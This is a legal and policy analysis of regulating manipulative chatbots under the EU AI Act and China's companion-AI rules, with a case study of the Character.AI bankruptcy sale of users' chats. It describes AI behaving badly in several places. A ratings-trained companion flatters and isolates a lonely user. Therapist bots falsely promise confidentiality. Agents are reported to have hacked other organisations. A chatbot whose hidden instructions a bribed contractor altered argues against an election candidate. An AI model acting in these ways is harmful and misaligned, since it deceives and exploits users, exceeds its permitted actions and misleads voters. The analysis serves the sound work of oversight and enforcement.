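Point (b) of Article 5 bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic position, such as extreme poverty. The harm must again be significant, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that these people's vulnerability already limits that ability.

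One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that persuades people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Another is a system that imitates human emotion so well that children form unhealthy attachments to it.

Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can be lonely. The Commission says point (a) may still cover a system that exploits it. But a regulator can't use the easier of the two bans against a companion app for adults, even though loneliness may be the main reason people use the app.

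### Duties on the most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

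ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code singles out four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On manipulation, the Code mainly covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A provider first writes scenarios of how this might happen. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until it is. The law firm BCLP says the provider must send a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure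 and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

This is similar to the threat modelling that security teams do. The provider starts with what could go wrong rather than with a complaint, and has to consider what strangers might do with the model. Even a company that leaves persuasion out of its safety policy, as OpenAI has since April 2025, must consider manipulation if it follows the Code.

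Under Article 5, both providers and deployers can be responsible for what a system does to people, whereas the duties on the most capable models apply only to the model's provider. The provider can breach them by assessing the model badly, before anyone has used it. But a provider that assessed the model properly may have met these duties even if somebody later uses the model to manipulate voters.

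### A companion that makes its user dependent

Suppose a small company builds a companion app on another company's model and trains it further on users' ratings. Nobody plans to make users dependent, but the chatbot learns to say that it misses them and understands them better than their friends do. A lonely 34-year-old woman starts spending five hours a night with it. Eight months later, she has stopped seeing her friends, and her doctor is treating her for depression.

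Article 5 can apply to the company because it put the app on the EU market, even if it didn't plan to manipulate users. The company would probably argue that the manipulation was incidental, but that argument would be weak if it had never tested for dependence or looked at why some users stayed for hours.

The authority would need evidence that the chatbot's remarks impaired her judgement, since she may simply have enjoyed its company. It could ask the company for an experiment that compared users with and without such remarks, or order its own tests. Depression and the loss of her friends would probably count as significant harm. The company could blame other events in her life, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that a provider could neither foresee nor control. But the authority, unlike a plaintiff in a product liability case, doesn't have to prove what made this woman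 ill if it can show that the app is reasonably likely to do significant harm to users like her.

She is an adult whose only vulnerability was loneliness, so point (b) would not help. If she were 14, it probably would.

The Code would not apply to the small company, but it could apply to the provider of the underlying model. That provider should have considered whether the model could manipulate people over long conversations, and might have warned its business customers or trained the model to behave differently. Still, one woman's depression falls far short of a risk to a whole population, and the AI Office might find nothing wrong with an assessment that concentrated on election campaigns.

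The Act gives her a right to complain to the authority but no right to compensation, which she would have to claim under the Product Liability Directive or another law.

### Are the bans too narrow?

Krook thinks the Act doesn't go far enough, and considers the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza. On one reading, Article 5 would have banned the chatbot. But an authority would have to prove that the chatbot purposefully manipulated him, which Krook calls "an exceptionally high bar", and that the conversations caused his death even though he was already in despair. The Commission's reading makes manipulation easier to prove because it doesn't require a human to have intended it, but it helps much less with proving causation.

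Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Krook doubts that this helps much against manipulation. Some users still think a labelled chatbot is human, and there is evidence that labels can increase people's trust in an AI system.

The Commission argues for reading these bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and bring the Act's highest fines. A broad ban could also catch useful products. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it isn't likely to do them significant harm. That example will be uncomfortable for anyone who objects to bypassing people's judgement, whatever the result.

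Manipulation that causes less harm can still violate the EU's unfair practices law, which has no threshold of significant harm, or its data protection law. The narrow bans in Article 5 are therefore defensible, as long as somebody enforces the other laws against chatbots. Companies also can't assume that manipulation is legal because it complies with Article 5.

### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. If the same company built both the chatbot and its model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the AI Office can act instead. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A companion app maker with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €700,000.

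The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office for this work and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

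No authority appears to have announced an Article 5 case over a manipulative chatbot. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in September, but these covered safety, security and copyright. The following month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the AI Office's first real test, over OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other organisations. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The dispute could matter for manipulation too, because the Act exempts research and testing before release, and the Commission's guidelines apply this exemption to experiments with manipulative techniques.

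Other European laws have reached chatbots sooner. Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under data protection law (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that must meet stricter safety rules (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*). Those rules, set by the Digital Services Act, require the largest services to assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being. This duty may suit the problem of dependence better than either part of the AI Act because it doesn't require proof that the chatbot manipulated anyone, but it would not cover a small companion app.

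### China's rules for emotional chatbots

Five Chinese agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, issued interim measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, according to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

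The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the rules partly to the Character.AI case, which Chinese policy discussions often cite. An influential Chinese safety framework had already listed dependence on humanlike AI as a risk in September 2025.

Article 8 forbids providers from flattering users excessively, or making them emotionally dependent or addicted, in ways that damage their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests. Both rules require some harm, but neither requires it to be "significant". Article 10 goes further and bars providers from setting dependence, control of users' psychology or the replacement of social contact as a goal of the service. Like the duty of loyalty, this rule concerns what a company designs its chatbot to achieve.

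When a user asks to leave, by a button, voice or keyword, Article 19 of the measures requires the provider to stop the service promptly and not to hinder the user by continuing the conversation. Jessie's plea would break this rule whatever the user's age, and even if the user left at once.

Providers must also remind every user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of dependence, they must display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. The app in the example would have had to remind the woman twice a night. If a user seems about to attempt suicide or is losing a large amount of money, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft would also have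 banned simulated relatives for older users. The final text dropped this ban and encourages companionship services for older people.

A provider must submit an assessment to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches a service, makes major changes based on new technology, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must also submit one when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The assessment covers training data, how long people use the service, how it handles crises, and complaints. App stores must check that a service has an assessment before listing the app.

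Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) calls these "safety assessments", but "security assessments" would be an equally good translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The measures use it both for protecting a user from suicide and for protecting the state. Article 1 lists national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights as aims. Article 8's list of forbidden conduct begins with content that endangers national security, incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", the Chinese authorities' term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's history. Self-harm, dependence and manipulation come later in the list.

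In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese law scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the measures for loose definitions and for leaving it unclear who is responsible. They want separate duties for companies that provide a service directly and those that do so indirectly. They would also consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

### What each law can do

| | EU: Article 5 | EU: duties on the most capable models | China: interim measures |
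|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible** | Providers and deployers | The model's provider | The service's provider, plus app stores for their checks |
| **Threats covered** | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm, in commerce or elsewhere | Large-scale manipulation that a model makes possible | Dependence, psychological manipulation, obstructed exits and forbidden political content |
| **Threats missed** | Smaller harms, and systems used only for national security | Most harm to individuals, and less capable models | Services without continuing emotional interaction, and probably providers abroad |
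| **Possible orders** | Correct the system or withdraw it | Reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | Correct the service, stop new registrations or close it |
| **Maximum fine** | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 |

China's fines are tiny compared with Europe's, so the main deterrent is the power to close a service. The Chinese rules are much easier to apply to a companion app, because an inspector can check in an afternoon whether the app lets people leave, while a European case under Article 5 may take months of gathering evidence about harm. But the Chinese rules mostly don't cover influence that works through ordinary information, such as a shopping assistant's hidden preference for one brand.

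Combining the approaches lets the EU act against manipulation that nobody intended and look for dangerous abilities in a model before its release. But it also leaves several authorities with overlapping responsibilities. A complaint about a companion app might belong with the market surveillance, consumer or data protection authority, and each may reasonably wait for another to act.

In China, one set of rules covers more of the problem, but the agencies that protect users from dependence also police what chatbots may discuss. Providers have to monitor intimate conversations to spot dependence or a crisis, and they must know whom to contact. A user who confides political doubts to a companion chatbot has reason to worry about this monitoring. Legislators elsewhere could copy the rule on leaving a conversation without adopting the monitoring or the controls on speech, because enforcing that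 rule doesn't require knowing who the user is or what they believe.

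## Choosing an approach: the sale of Character.AI's chat records

Several approaches can apply to one manipulative chatbot, and few agencies or law firms can afford to pursue them all at once. Five questions, asked in this order, help to decide where to start:

1. Is there an outside adversary? If there is, begin with security, because the attack may continue while lawyers prepare a case. The provider may also be a victim, with evidence it is willing to share.
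2. Is there a commercial relationship? A consumer agency can act against a business that misleads or pressures its own customers, even if each of them lost only a little.
3. Is there a provable injury? A product liability case usually needs one, such as a death or a diagnosed illness.
4. Did the user rely on the system as a confidant? If so, consider a loyalty claim, but bring another claim with it, because American courts may not accept that the company owed the duty.
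5. Is the aim to stop the conduct, compensate people, deter other companies or prevent a future harm? Account bans and injunctions stop conduct. Damages and refunds compensate, penalties and the surrender of profits deter, and safety rules or conditions on a sale prevent.

Several answers may be yes, in which case the aim should decide what to do first.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a difficult test because its characters encouraged users to confide in them, and the records of those chats would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the users later.

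### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it sells its assets under court supervision. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

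On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to make the opening bid for its app, its AI models and its users' chats. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's backer confidential, arguing that publicity could expose the backer's investment strategy.

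The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale later that month. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some were sexual, and in others people discussed suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. The records also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the records.

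The 42 attorneys general wanted the court to reject the bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. On 24 November, Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

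Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. News reports have given very different prices, mostly because they describe different things. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, gives enough detail to reconcile them:

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Smirks and Pangs' opening offer in cash, on top of liabilities it would take over |
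| $24.7 million | The cash in its winning bid |
| Over $32 million | The same winning bid, including the part that isn't cash |
| $22.5 million | The backup bid from Immersive Holdings, which also had a non-cash part |
| $20 million | Disney's separate bid for a licence to some of the technology, without the app or the chats |

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the app running, and that the records would move with it so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and old conversations. It also said that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to the buyer.

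That concession, which followed the states' challenge, is substantial but leaves gaps. Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the 2.1 million figure counts accounts whose holders said they were under 18. Children who lied about their age are therefore counted as adults. The states also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but someone who was 16 in 2023 now has an adult's account.

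Shannon has not yet approved either sale. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete both deals around 31 December.

### Who could use the records against people?

A security team would ask who might want these records. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge about data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors. A blackmailer would probably want the sexual chats most. The risk scores could be more useful for manipulation because, depending on what Character.AI flagged, they may amount to a list of people in crisis, and a buyer wouldn't have to work out which users were susceptible.

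The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. Naming Octave makes a hidden foreign buyer less likely, though it doesn't reveal who has invested in Octave's fund. A US government committee reviews foreign investment in companies that hold sensitive data about Americans. In 2019 it pressed the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell the app.

Character.AI is responsible for guarding the records until the sale closes, and the buyer is responsible afterwards. It would be enough to show that the records are dangerous in the wrong hands and that the contract does little to prevent that, without proving that anyone has been injured. The court could ban resale, make the buyer report any change of owner, and require the parties to delete the risk scores and old IP addresses.

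The government has the same power over foreign buyers when a company is insolvent. But the data is less safe, because a company running out of money has less to spend on guarding it and a strong reason to accept the highest bid.

### Did Character.AI break its privacy promises?

The consumer protection case depends partly on two passages in Character.AI's privacy policy. In one, the company told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The other allowed it to disclose information as part of a merger or asset sale. Character.AI argues that the policy permits the transfer, while the states emphasise the promise not to sell.

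The difference matters because of section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains. If a company's privacy policy bars it from giving personally identifiable information to outsiders, it can sell that information only if the sale complies with the policy or the court approves it after a hearing and advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. To approve the sale, the judge must also find that nobody has shown it would break another law. The states say their own laws forbid this sale, so if Shannon agrees, an ombudsman's approval wouldn't be enough.

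Congress added this restriction in 2005, after a similar dispute. The bankrupt online toy shop Toysmart had tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share, and the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. A Disney subsidiary, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid $50,000 so the shop would destroy the data.

If Character.AI is right about its policy, section 363(b)(1) doesn't bar the sale. The states would then have to rely on consumer law, where what the chatbots told users may be better evidence than the policy. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that a chatbot told a user who asked about privacy, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." A reasonable consumer could well believe that reply, even though a judge might not regard it as a privacy policy.

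The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, also weakened the company's argument by pointing out that Character.AI had changed the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was already trying to sell its assets. An investigator would compare the old and new versions and check what users were told about the change, because people who confided in a character in 2024 did so under the promise that applied then.

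The Trustee's office asked for an ombudsman in October, with support from 39 states and the District of Columbia. Character.AI replied that it didn't need one and couldn't afford a much longer process. According to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), the Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. She must report to the court before any sale (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

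The company's claim that users need their old chats is reasonable for people who still use the app. But the app had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so even if all of them were American adults, about 7 million of the adult US accounts would be dormant. The buyer can keep the service going for current users without the chats of people who have left. Shannon could let the buyer have active accounts and require Character.AI to delete the rest unless their owners ask otherwise.

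Character.AI is responsible for the promises it made before the sale, and the buyer is responsible for what it does afterwards. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but states can still enforce their consumer laws and win injunctions. They will have more trouble collecting penalties, because they have to wait with other creditors. Character.AI states in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, so the buyer might not inherit a penalty for past conduct.

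### What happens to the models and to people already hurt?

Keeping children's chats out of the sale doesn't remove what the AI models learned from them. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains models on users' conversations, and the buyer would get the models. The states have also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones cites a 2022 case in which the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo app collected from children without permission.

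Destroying all of Character.AI's models would probably close the app. But the company told the proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The court might be able to use those records to determine which models are lawful to sell.

For product safety, it matters more whether the models are dangerous. North Carolina's attorney general worries that a buyer could lift the company's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. The staff who understand the safeguards may also leave. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, while the original contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. The states argue that nobody can transfer the app without the safeguards their companion chatbot laws require.

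If the app injures someone in 2027, the buyer may find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the risks. Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given to the court or the states, so an injured user's lawyer could try to obtain that information to show what the buyer knew.

People the app has already hurt are in a much weaker position. Any damages they win from Character.AI must come from what is left after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. The two sales would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, against more than $50 million of debt. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed. If those losses continued, it would lose over $20 million more by the end of December.

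Families would therefore look for insurance or for another defendant with money, as Megan Garcia did when she sued Google as well as Character.AI. They might also try to sue the buyer. In 2016, a federal appeals court allowed some drivers to sue the reorganised General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a "free and clear" sale in 2009, because the old company hadn't properly notified them of the sale. Users who never heard about the Character.AI sale might make a similar argument.

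### Can a confidant sell what people confided?

The loyalty argument would remain even if Character.AI's privacy policy were clear and honest. In tests by consumer groups, the five most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. One said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." That sounds very much like the undertaking courts look for before treating someone as a fiduciary.

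Character.AI could reply that users wrote many of the characters and that the app labels them as fictional. This argument is serious for a character like a medieval queen but weaker for one that calls itself a therapist. The company hosted those characters, profited from them and kept the transcripts.

A duty of loyalty would not necessarily forbid the sale. Lawyers can sell their practices, including the clients' files, but under the American Bar Association's model rules the buyer must be a lawyer, who owes the clients the same duties. The seller must also write to every client, who has 90 days to object or collect the file. By contrast, Character.AI's sale is expected to close only 80 days after the bankruptcy filing, and the original contract required a court order that would move the chats without users' further consent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving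 chats without further consent*. The buyer would also get the app's advertising accounts, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). Character.AI says it doesn't share chats for advertising, but the buyer would have a new incentive to do so.

Anyone bringing a loyalty claim would have to show that users reasonably relied on the promise of confidentiality. The best remedy would be an order requiring the company to get users' permission before moving their chats. Making the company surrender its gains would help less, because even if the buyer had paid the full $24.7 million for the chats alone, that would be little more than a dollar per US account.

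Insolvency also creates a conflict between loyalty to creditors and loyalty to users. Managers of a bankrupt company must try to get a good price for its creditors, and intimate records are worth more to a buyer who can use them without restrictions. If a court recognised a duty to users, it would have to decide how that duty limits what the managers may sell. Users who won only a claim for money would probably have to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

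### Where to start with Character.AI

This case involves a commercial relationship, a few people with provable injuries, and many users who treated the characters as confidants. It has no known adversary. The urgent aim is to prevent misuse of the records, because nobody can get them back once a buyer has sold them on.

Consumer protection should therefore be the main approach, because it already has a court in session, a statute on selling personal data, and 42 public officials who can argue for users who don't know about the hearing. The loyalty argument is a reason not to let an unread clause in a privacy policy settle the matter, and most of the conditions that a sale should carry come from the security approach. Product liability matters a great deal to the families, but their claims can continue afterwards if the court preserves the evidence.

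*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states set out nine conditions for a sale and that Character.AI's template contract contained none of them. Shannon can still write such conditions into the order that approves the sale. Timing also matters, because once the deal closes, the buyer will have the records and the seller will have little money and few staff.

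### A chatbot steered from abroad

Now suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes a contractor who maintains a popular chatbot's hidden instructions. For six weeks before an election, without the provider's knowledge, the chatbot argues against one candidate whenever users ask about politics.

This case involves an adversary, so it belongs with security from the start. The provider should compare the chatbot's instructions with the version it approved, restore that version, lock the contractor out and save the logs. It should then tell the authorities, who may be able to find out who paid the bribe. All of this could begin within hours.

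Going through the other questions helps avoid wasted effort. Consumer law and product liability mostly don't cover political persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission has treated careless data security as an unfair practice, so a consumer agency might still ask why one contractor could change the instructions without review. But it would struggle to show a substantial injury.

The provider may have been careless, but it wasn't disloyal, even if some users had trusted the chatbot for years. A duty of candour would require it to tell the people affected. Few conversations concern elections, so the provider could find those in its logs and write only to the users involved, rather than alarm everyone.

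If the provider found the instructions and stayed silent to protect its reputation, a consumer agency would have a much better case, because the provider would be concealing a fact that might lead customers to leave.

### How the approaches help and obstruct each other

Investigators may want to watch the bribed contractor for a few days to identify the people behind the bribe, but the chatbot would keep misleading voters during that time. The provider could reduce this conflict by restoring the chatbot's instructions immediately and delaying only the public announcement, although the contractor might then realise that someone had noticed the tampering. Either way, an official should set a date by which users must be told.

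Secrecy has caused a different problem in the Character.AI case. The company wanted to protect its bidder's commercial information, but the states couldn't judge the danger to users without knowing who the bidder was. Making approval conditional on disclosure worked quickly. A court could also make approval conditional on disclosing the safety information that the bidders received.

Deleting a teenager's chats protects the teenager from a careless buyer, but those chats may be the only proof of how a character encouraged self-harm. An independent custodian could keep a sealed copy for users who have claims and destroy the rest after a deadline. The court could set aside part of the sale price to fund the custodian before creditors divide the remainder.

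Agencies can save each other work by sharing evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' figure of more than 21 million accounts came from company records cited in Kentucky's lawsuit. One state's investigation therefore helped 41 other attorneys general. But confidential settlements can leave the next family or agency to discover the same facts again.

Sharing information with security agencies is harder. Their evidence may be classified and so difficult to use in an ordinary lawsuit, and a provider that expects to be sued may tell them less. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using a provider's prompt report of an attack as evidence against the provider, but still let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. This would encourage reporting without giving the provider immunity.

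The parties may also blame one another. Character.AI can point to its privacy policy, the buyer can say it never made the promises, and Disney can say it isn't taking any chats. Each may be partly right, but users could be left with nobody to hold to account. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* that the proposed order for Disney's purchase includes a release of claims going back to the beginning of time. A court can deal with this by naming in the order who must delete data, answer users' requests and keep evidence, and by refusing to approve the sale until each party accepts its duties.

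### Responsibility, threats and remedies

| Approach | Who is responsible | Threats it covers | Threats it misses | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | The attacker, with providers and governments responsible for defence | Foreign campaigns, planted material, hostile use of intimate records | A company manipulating its own customers, and accidents in training | Bans, removal of planted material, sanctions, limits on who can buy data |
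| **Consumer protection** | The business that deals with the customer | False promises, hidden sponsorship, pressure to keep paying | Most political persuasion, culprits out of reach, harms that are hard to price | Injunctions, refunds, penalties, deletion of data and models |
| **Product safety** | Whoever designed or supplied the product, and sometimes its suppliers or executives | Dangerous designs and missing warnings, whether or not anyone intended harm | Manipulation that changes only beliefs, time spent or small sums | Damages, safer designs, warnings |
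| **Loyalty** | The company that invited the user's trust, if the law recognises the duty | Self-dealing, betrayed confidences, steering that leaves no injury | Outsiders whom the user never trusted, and models with no company behind them | Surrender of profits, removal of conflicts of interest, consent before confidences change hands |
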